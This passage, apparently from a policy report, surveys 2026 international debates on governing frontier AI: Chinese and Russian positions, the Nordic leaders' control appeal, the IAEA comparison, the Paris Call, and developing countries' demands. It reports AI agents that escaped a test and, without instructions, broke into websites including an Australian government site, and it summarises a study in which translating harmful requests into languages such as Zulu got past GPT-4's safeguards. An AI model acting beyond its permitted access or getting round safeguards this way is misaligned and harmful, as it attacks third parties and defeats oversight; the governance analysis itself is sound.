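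Several prominent Chinese scientists have asked for limits on development itself. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Chinese and Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This process alarmed Amodei two years later. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as researchers define it, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. These scientists do not speak for the government, but they are respected experts whom Chinese officials could consult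 if they wanted to discuss a limit.

The companies' record is mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that this would be only a step towards superintelligence. But seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include testing their models for dangerous behaviour. The Beijing developer Zhipu had gone further in May 2024, when it joined American and other companies at a summit in Seoul in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. This conditional limit on training has little force if a company can raise its thresholds when they become inconvenient.

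China's response to a proposed limit may depend on its form. A pause that starts everywhere on the same date would preserve American companies' lead. If developers instead agree to stop at a certain level of ability, those behind can keep working until they reach it, and the lead disappears. Beijing therefore has reason to prefer a limit on ability, while Washington has reason to prefer a simultaneous pause.

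### The charge of self-interest

Western critics say that Beijing appeals to openness because it is trying to catch up with the United States. In their view, its complaints about monopoly are aimed at American export controls, and its free models are a good way to win users from American companies. Plenty of evidence supports this reading. In July 2026 Xi criticised the restrictions on advanced chips and said that AI should not be one country's solo undertaking but "a symphony of international cooperation", according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). China had already shown that it would guard technology in which it was ahead. In August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its own list of controlled exports.

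China's principle can be right even though it serves China's interests, because smaller countries would benefit from a free choice of suppliers. But the record on exports suggests that Beijing might be less willing to share if Chinese companies took the lead.

China's defenders reply that it regulates AI at home and has proposed more international institutions than Washington has. It does regulate AI at home, and this matters more than many American critics acknowledge. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion, so Beijing can evidently make powerful companies wait. But these rules govern public release, and much of their purpose is to control what people read. They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they would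 not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's.

The second claim is also true, but China gives up little by making proposals until someone accepts them. WAICO does not bind Chinese laboratories to anything they would dislike. Because Washington has rejected global controls, China can speak in favour of them without saying which of its own training runs it would give up. An American offer of a mutual limit would force Beijing to answer. Without one, neither China's critics nor its defenders can prove how it would respond.

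### Russia's variant and the BRICS statement

Russia agrees with China that people must stay in control of AI, but would let each government decide how. According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that human control was the first requirement for reducing the risks, that states should decide on the controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus means that states adopt a text only if none objects.

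Russia is closer to Kratsios than to Fu on who should write the rules. Russia and the United States both want national governments to write them, whereas China at least proposes common technical standards and a shared system for emergencies.

Moscow also wants talks to be strictly intergovernmental and to decide by consensus. Under the first condition, the companies that train frontier models and the scientists who study them would take part only through a government. None of the four experts who briefed the Council that day could have spoken independently. Consensus would give each government a veto, which matters greatly to Russia because it trains no leading frontier model and would otherwise have little influence over the countries that do. Russia is also willing to oppose a measure almost alone. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution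 on military uses of AI, which passed because the Assembly can decide by majority.

Russia has its own AI law, in force since September 2026, and promotes its approach through BRICS, WAICO and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders called for AI governance with the UN at its centre, respect for national laws and sovereignty, and more access and training for developing countries. They also wanted to manage the risks but proposed no cap on frontier training. Their statement suited China, which has frontier companies; Russia, which wants decisions to stay national; and members that mainly need access.

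India endorsed the Rio statement but has been more cautious about bodies led by China. It was not on WAICO's list of members in August 2026. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but the leaders' declaration reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine member states but not India. A government can evidently share China's objection to monopoly without wanting the alternative to be based in Shanghai.

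## The case for common standards and an international institution

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They and their co-signatories want common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and perhaps a new international institution, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, whose countries also belong to China's new organisation in Shanghai.

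Støre had explained his reasons a few days earlier, arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Norway can shut an arms factory in Norway, but the companies he was worried about are in California, so he needed other governments to join him. Some did so quickly. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, answered his message within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report.

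### What the leaders ask for

The official text, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
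3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders address the first demand to companies, but only a law could make a test mandatory for every company, and they do not say who would pass it. More tests before deployment might catch a dangerous model before customers get it, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and a careless test could cause another. The safety protocols would therefore have to cover how companies run the tests, including which outside systems a model can reach during testing.

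Smaller countries have the most to gain from the second demand. Moldova cannot examine every model its citizens use, but it could rely on a German or Singaporean evaluation if both countries tested for the same dangers in the same way. Shared incident reports would also help, since Australians learned only in September that an agent had entered a government website in June. Neither measure needs a new institution. In November 2024, the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, Singapore and the United States, launched a network of public institutes that test AI.

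The signatories want AI to stay under human "direction, oversight and control". In some circumstances that would require a slowdown, because if a developer cannot control a model, the obvious remedy is to stop making it more capable until someone can. Støre came close to saying this in the press release for the launch, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. In the appeal itself, the leaders warn that rapid development poses serious risks without proper management, but the remedy they ask for is stronger oversight. The milder wording probably made it easier for governments with large AI plans of their own, such as the United Arab Emirates, to sign. But it also means that a signature is little evidence of whether a government would support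 a pause.

### Who signed and who did not

Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign, and no Latin American country did.

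Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, though Finland's double signature may account for the difference. She notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. France's absence was surprising because its foreign minister was about to ask the Security Council for an international framework.

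The appeal stayed open to other leaders after its launch. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that Stubb and Støre held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October. Attending did not amount to signing. Romania, which had not signed at launch, sent its foreign minister and offered to share its expertise. The minister also raised disinformation and military uses of AI, which the appeal does not mention. A broader agenda gives more governments a reason to attend but makes it harder for them to complete an agreement. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that Støre said afterwards that the participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings, and that experts from interested countries are due to discuss possible international mechanisms.

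Reporter.gr observes that the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly represent consumers of AI, while the leading developers are elsewhere. It is easy to demand rules for other countries' companies, as Washington could point out, but the signatories' citizens bear some of the risk. One of the agents had already reached Australia when Albanese signed.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

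According to A News, Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Guterres also supports exploring an AI institution with the three functions the leaders list, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The IAEA comparison fits some of those functions much better than others.

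The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works best for standards. The IAEA publishes detailed guidance on subjects such as reactor design and radioactive waste. Most of it binds a government only if that government adopts it, but regulators around the world use it because few could write their own. An AI institution could publish similar guidance on safety tests and incident reports. It would have to work much faster, because a reactor may run for sixty years, whereas a test of a model's hacking skills can become too easy within months.

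The IAEA's methods of verification are harder to apply to AI. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium they find, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. A model's abilities cannot be weighed, and a thief can copy its parameters while leaving the original in place, so a check of the inventory would find nothing missing. Chips and data centres are easier to count, which is why most schemes for inspecting AI start with them.

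The leaders are also vague about what their institution would verify. Stanciuc describes a body that would verify compliance, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes one that would carry out checks. The official text uses only the phrase "enable verification", which could mean a corps of international inspectors or a small office that helps national regulators agree on methods.

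The proposal's third function, convening states, departs from the nuclear model. The IAEA's Board of Governors can report a country to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. Under the Nordic proposal, states would meet because a model had become dangerously capable, even if its developer had broken no rule. If an American company found that its new model could disable hospital networks, for example, a meeting could give other countries a chance to repair theirs before the model, or a copy of it, became widely available. But the leaders do not say what states could do once they had met. Unless states had already agreed on a duty to delay or restrict such a model, the company could proceed with it during the talks.

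The nuclear comparison is weakest on who has to accept inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. An AI agency on that model would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya but leave out the largest American and Chinese laboratories, which are the ones that worry the signatories. The IAEA has also never limited how quickly the nuclear powers could improve their weapons, because Washington and Moscow negotiated those limits with each other.

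Carney has proposed a different kind of body for "technological stability", which would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20, a group of the largest economies, set up that board in 2009 after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. They agree on non-binding standards, which each member applies at home. A similar body for AI would suit Washington's view that nations should make their own laws, and governments could create it without a treaty, but it could not make an unwilling member comply. Voluntary standards may be enough for common testing methods. A limit on training would cost companies far more, and they would press their governments to ignore it.

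### The Paris Call and access to markets

France has promoted a narrower agreement that includes companies directly. In November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, along with ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. All the governments except France had signed the Nordic appeal when it launched. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems if things go wrong. The signatories will also disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose.

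The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the Nordic appeal, and it could apply to a model still in testing. Its value depends on who decides that something has gone wrong. If the company decides, it will be judging its own failure when stopping is most expensive. BetaKit points out that nobody has yet explained how the signatories would enforce the commitments. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

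The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has raised the idea of tying market access to the Call. This would give countries without frontier companies some power over those that have them. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy people, and a developer that wanted to sell to them would have to accept the conditions. Those conditions could cover how a model is developed as well as the product on sale. A government could refuse to admit any model from a company that will not let evaluators watch its training runs, just as food importers sometimes have to open foreign factories to inspectors.

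Threatening to exclude companies from the European market has two difficulties. A company may leave the market, at least for a while, and European businesses would then have weaker tools. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable. The American government may also retaliate, since Trump has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules. The threat of exclusion would be more credible if Canada, Australia, Singapore and the other signatories applied the same conditions, which is a good practical argument for common standards.

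### Red lines and a convention

Campaigners had asked for something firmer a year before the Nordic appeal. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the bans. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised it. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The supporters included Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

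Under the Nordic appeal, states meet to decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold. A red line settles the response in advance, which leaves less room for a powerful country to delay. It also requires governments to agree on the response before they know whose model will be affected, and they have not done so. On 1 December 2026, a month before the campaign's deadline, Hungary's technology minister was still urging the EU to start work on an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

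The agreements on biological weapons and human cloning that the campaigners cite are less encouraging than they sound. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. UN members failed to agree on a cloning treaty and in 2005 adopted only a non-binding declaration. Both agreements did help to make the practices disreputable, and few scientists now want to be known for either. But disrepute would be a weaker deterrent where a company might cross a line by accident, for example by training a model that turns out to be able to copy itself to other computers.

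Türkiye, whose foreign minister signed the Nordic appeal, has proposed a UN convention on AI. Unlike an appeal, a convention is a treaty and would bind the countries that ratify it. The Canadian research centre CIGI argues for one kind of treaty in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Like Guterres, it stresses that the dangers cross borders.

In a framework convention, countries first accept general duties and a way of working together, and later add detailed rules in separate protocols. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little of them, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with limits on specific chemicals, and its members have tightened those limits several times since. The approach partly answers Kratsios's complaint that governments cannot regulate what they do not understand, because it lets them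 postpone the technical figures until they know more. The risk is that countries may sign the easy first part, claim credit for it and never agree on the limits.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country leads the G20. Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The G20 includes most of the governments missing from the Nordic appeal, among them the United States, China, India, Japan and France. Burnham would need their consent, since the G20 works by consensus.

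The plans need not compete. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November, ministers from the two countries agreed to look for ways their initiatives could strengthen international cooperation. They also want each country's AI testing institutes to share methods and knowledge of the risks. The statement creates no legal obligations. The smaller group could sensibly work out common tests and incident reports, which Burnham could then put to the G20 as something that already works.

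### Thresholds nobody has defined

The Nordic leaders do not say which capabilities would bring states together, and Hindustan Times (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate this. Until they do, the institution's most original function cannot work, because a government whose company had built an alarming model could deny that the model had crossed any threshold.

Governments can start from a danger that the United States and many developing countries have already agreed on. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States, India, Japan, France and Kenya among the countries that agreed, but not China.

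States still have to turn the word "meaningfully" into a test. Suppose evaluators gave two groups of biology graduates the same laboratory planning task, and only one group could use the model. States would have to decide how much better that group must do before the model counts as dangerous, and whether to test the model with its safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards gives a better idea of the danger, because someone who stole the parameters could remove the model's refusals. A company would prefer to test the version it sells, which refuses harmful requests. Experts can design such a test, but governments must choose the level of risk they will accept. It was reasonable to leave that choice out of a two-page appeal, but an institution would be of little use if it opened before governments had made the choice.

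### Enforcing the law that exists

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the whole effort addresses the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, according to cash.ch. A worldwide treaty would take years, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, and to make developers liable for the damage. He argues that the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

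Treaties are usually slow. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957, even though both superpowers came to support it. Countries can agree faster after a shock if the commitments are small. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Shared reporting of AI incidents would be a similarly small commitment. A system of inspections and limits would almost certainly take longer, and Amodei's worst fears concern the next six to twelve months.

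Existing law can do more than readers of the appeal might think. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models on the European market to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

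Hacking laws are less promising. The main American law covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI's executives intended an attack that their agents began without instructions. Victims could still sue the company for negligence. Such liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it applies only after the damage is done, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. It also depends on courts and officials in the company's home country, and Kenya, for example, cannot make the US Justice Department open a case.

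So Spielkamp's argument is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but a much weaker reason not to negotiate one. It applies most strongly to Ursula von der Leyen, who signed the appeal as president of the European Commission, because her officials can already demand evidence from developers and fine them without anyone else's agreement.

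## What developing countries ask for, and where they disagree

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning control by a few states or companies over who may build or use advanced AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his speech and those of ten other governments. Nearly all the developing countries among them want more influence over AI, but they ask for quite different things.

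Some developing countries mainly want a say in the rules, while others want the means to test and regulate AI at home, or access to the technology itself. A country can get any of these without the rest. A health ministry that buys a complete American system gains access but no influence over how the supplier trains its next model. A state with a vote at the UN may have nobody who can tell whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

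### A say in the rules

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made this demand most directly, telling the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in shaping those rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or receive standards they had barely helped to write, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

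They argue that people exposed to a danger should have some influence over it, and the agent on the Australian government website illustrates the point. In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah adds that African countries mostly consume frontier models but may bear a disproportionate share of the resulting fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, though he doesn't estimate that share. Rich countries probably have more to lose in total because they have more money and more services online, but poor countries have far fewer resources to repair the damage.

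The speakers did not specify how states would make decisions. "The opportunity to shape" a rule could mean a vote or a week to send in comments. In the General Assembly every state has one vote, and the G77 could pass almost any resolution if its members voted together, but the resolution would not bind OpenAI or Alibaba. The Security Council can bind states. Pakistan and DR Congo were elected members when their ministers spoke, but neither had a veto.

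Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had asked for something similar two years earlier. He told the Assembly in September 2024 that AI was creating an oligopoly of knowledge, with power concentrated in a few companies in even fewer countries, and he called for intergovernmental governance in which every state had a seat. Brazil evidently cares more about having a say than about who hosts the forum. It has since joined China's new organisation in Shanghai, and in September 2026 it also signed a general declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the EU, Barbados, Canada, India and Kenya, among others.

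### The means to test and respond

DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, asked for practical help as well as influence. She backed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every state, and a proposed fund to help countries build their own capacity. Mottley gave a reason for such help at a summit in Barbados two months later, saying that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

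Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These teams help organisations stop cyberattacks and recover from them. Gill took the figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The Bank counts about 25 countries as low-income, so at least roughly three-quarters of them have no team.

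The comparison leaves out most of the governments in this debate. DR Congo is a low-income country, but Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan are middle-income, and the Bank classes Barbados as high-income. Barbados could afford to pay a few AI specialists, but with only about 280,000 people, it would have trouble finding and keeping them.

Testing an AI system takes different skills from stopping a cyberattack, and some tests are cheap. If a hospital in northern Nigeria wanted a chatbot to advise pregnant women in Hausa, nurses could write a few hundred questions, put them to the chatbot and mark the answers without owning any advanced chips. Finding out whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen is much harder, because it takes biologists, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation. For the gravest dangers, most countries will have to rely on other people's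 results, and they need a reason to trust them. According to the United Nations, Guterres told the Global Dialogue in July that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align their tests and their ways of measuring risk.

The hospital would still need its own test, because many models are worse in languages with little written material online. Berliner Zeitung reports that Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said models perform considerably worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. He added that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations to catch up. In a brief released on 22 November, the panel recommended that countries test systems in their own languages to find where the systems fail or are unsafe.

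Poor language coverage can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, three computer scientists at Brown University, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By trying several of these languages, they got past its safeguards on 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have improved their models a great deal since then, but a model that passed its tests in English may still behave differently in Zulu.

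Kenya has sought this kind of capacity from several sources. It joined the network of public testing institutes in 2024, and its national AI strategy of March 2025 prioritises local data, research and computing infrastructure. Since then it has both signed the Nordic appeal and joined the organisation in Shanghai. A government that wants trained staff and working computers has little reason to choose between two suppliers of help unless one of them insists that it choose.

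### Access and a share of the value

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, concentrated on access, asking the General Assembly for technology transfer, skills and affordable modern technology. He said he did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide. The G77 has made the same demand. In a declaration on science and technology that its leaders adopted in Havana in September 2023, the group rejected technological monopolies and said states dominant in information technology should not use it to hold back others' development. Xi Jinping used very similar language a month later when he announced China's AI initiative. In the Havana declaration, the G77 asked for technology to be spread more widely but did not ask anyone to develop it more slowly.

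The Straits Times reports a World Bank estimate from August 2026 that AI could let developing countries make a hundred years' progress in ten, provided they soon improve their electricity supply, internet connections and workers' skills. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund had estimated a much smaller gain for sub-Saharan Africa. It said AI could, in the right circumstances, make the region's economy about 4% larger over ten years, which is about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Both estimates depend on countries being able to connect to the technology and use it, and a bigger role in writing international rules would not give them the electricity to do so.

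DR Congo and South Africa see access partly as a matter of fair exchange. Suminwa Tuluka linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals, and Lamola called for more beneficiation, or processing minerals at home before export. DR Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt, but Chinese companies refine most of it, and refiners and battery makers earn much of the profit.

The minerals give DR Congo less power over AI than its leaders might hope. Most cobalt goes into batteries for phones and electric cars. Data centres need some for their backup batteries, but a chip contains only a trace. When the Congolese government suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, the price roughly doubled, which hurt battery makers much more than AI companies. A similar restriction aimed at AI would add too little to companies' costs to change how anyone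 trains a model. The complaint about value is still fair. Congolese refineries could partly address it, but DR Congo would still need to get its AI from elsewhere.

Kenya has supplied labour on similar terms. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Nairobi less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such text from ChatGPT's users. These workers did some of the industry's most unpleasant safety work, mainly for customers in richer countries.

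### How much caution

The governments disagree most about whether AI needs restraint. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but he stressed what it could do for health care, education and farming. In September 2025 his government made its own attempt to address the language problem by releasing N-ATLaS, an open model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English, built on one of Meta's open-weight models. A ban on releasing such models would have prevented that project, so Nigeria has a practical reason to be suspicious of rules driven mainly by fear.

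Shettima sounded a little like President Trump, but Nigeria, unlike the United States, has no power to regulate the companies whose agents escaped. The US government has largely chosen not to use that power. Nigeria's optimism will not protect its people if those who worry about loss of control turn out to be right.

India wants the freedom to build its own AI. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the "right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. In March 2024 the Indian government approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion to fund Indian models and give researchers cheap access to chips. A training limit set at today's frontier would not restrict Indian developers for now, since they are well below it. But Jaishankar did not say where this right ends, and a country that expects to reach the frontier later has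 reason to dislike a limit that would restrict it then. He also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the global South, which makes India a potential supplier to other G77 countries.

Argentina and Barbados disagree more sharply. President Javier Milei told the Assembly that his country would not regulate in advance and would offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. Mottley wants those companies to pay when their agents do damage. If Barbados made developers fully liable, a company could run its agents from a country that had promised to protect it. Guterres told the Council that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports. Developing countries can enter such a race when they compete for investment, although people usually apply the warning to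 American and Chinese laboratories.

Pakistan's position lies between these. Its fear of gatekeeping has precedents in nuclear diplomacy. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only the states that tested a bomb before 1967. Since 2009 it has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, on the grounds that India would keep a larger stock. A pause in AI development on a fixed date would similarly favour the countries already ahead.

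Dar did not use this argument to reject pacing. His condition would rule out an agreement that let a few approved companies carry on while barring newcomers, or one that made safety an excuse to refuse ordinary customers. It could allow a published capability threshold that applied equally to every developer, provided other countries could still obtain models that had passed the tests. Even a fair limit might leave poorer countries further behind, depending on how the benefits of AI reach them.

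### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN brought many of these demands together at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the incidents in which AI models broke into websites had prompted the summit.

The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person and online, but more than 250 took part. They came from governments, technology companies, testing institutes, universities and civil society groups. The guest list included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. Military AI was not on the agenda, although Guterres used the occasion to repeat his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

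One roundtable dealt with managing risk, including how to evaluate models and learn from incidents, and another with access, inclusion and languages. Gill wanted the discussion of risk to go beyond the frontier laboratories, since any system can cause harm if people use it without proper safeguards. Harm from ordinary systems was probably more familiar to many of the countries present. A badly chosen algorithm can lead a welfare office to wrongly cut off a family's payments even if it isn't a frontier model, and slowing frontier development would not help that family.

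The hosts ended the day with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, took this as a response to her president's appeal. By then 32 states and the European Commission had signed that appeal, according to Global Issues.

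Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Pools make sense for small countries. Barbados might need a few hundred chips for a month to adapt an open-weight model to the local creole, Bajan, and then hardly any until its next project. If its neighbours used the same chips in between, they would all pay less. Such a pool could test and adapt models but would be far too small to train a frontier one. Its members would have to agree whose work comes first and where to put the machines, and the United States could still refuse to license the best chips for export.

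Mottley asked for more control over the products her country buys. In a conversation with Guterres, she agreed, when asked, that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes her as saying that the buyer's power to stop the service "has to be a condition of the sale".

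A national off-switch of this kind needs no treaty. Barbados could write its contracts to require the supplier to suspend the service on request. The government would also need a plan for running its hospitals and tax offices without the service, because the switch would offer little protection if officials were afraid to use it. A company might refuse to sell to a customer as small as Barbados on those terms, but the fifteen members of the Caribbean Community would be harder to ignore if they set the same condition together.

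But the switch would not have helped the bank. An escaped agent would probably be running in a data centre abroad, so cutting off Barbados's own access would not stop it. The bank's defenders might also lose access to their model if it came from the same company. Stopping the attacker would require a switch in the company's own data centre and an agreement on who could order its use.

Compensation is also difficult when the victim has no contract with the developer, since Barbados would have to win its case and then collect the money abroad. Gill suggested that countries might insure against some of the remaining risks. In 2007 sixteen Caribbean governments set up a shared insurance fund that pays out within about two weeks of a severe hurricane or earthquake, using measurements of the event rather than waiting for a full count of the damage. A similar fund for AI incidents would spare a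 bank years in court. But nobody can yet measure a cyberattack as precisely as wind speed, and unless developers paid the premiums, the people at risk would be paying for the developers' mistakes.

### Guterres's framework

Mediafax reports that Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica also quotes a milder version from the same day, in which he asked them only to "begin discussions" on it. The framework would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply these measures alone. Governments would also share information about serious incidents and near misses.

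A risk management framework is a method for finding dangers, measuring them and deciding what to do about them. The best-known example for AI is a voluntary guide that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2023. Gill said that the UN's version would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. That would suit a government that has no AI office and doesn't want to create one. The UN framework is also mild enough that Washington could find it hard to describe as global control.

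The framework does much less to slow developers down. Guterres said after the summit that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which is a fair definition of pacing. But a method that each country may adapt to its own needs cannot hold back a developer in another country. Even if independent evaluators found that a new American model could evade human control, the framework as Gill describes it would not oblige its developer to stop.

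The timetable is tight. States can discuss the framework at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at a Swiss AI summit in Geneva in June, but the British-hosted G20 summit in Manchester comes in December, just after the one-year period ends. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 and said he would advise his successor to give special attention to controlling AI.

### What was binding and what had money behind it

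Nothing agreed in Bridgetown is binding. The UN had said it planned no negotiated outcome, and the Call to Action is a political appeal from the hosts. Berliner Zeitung reports that it is not yet known which states will formally support the call, and that it found no evidence of commitments from the US or China.

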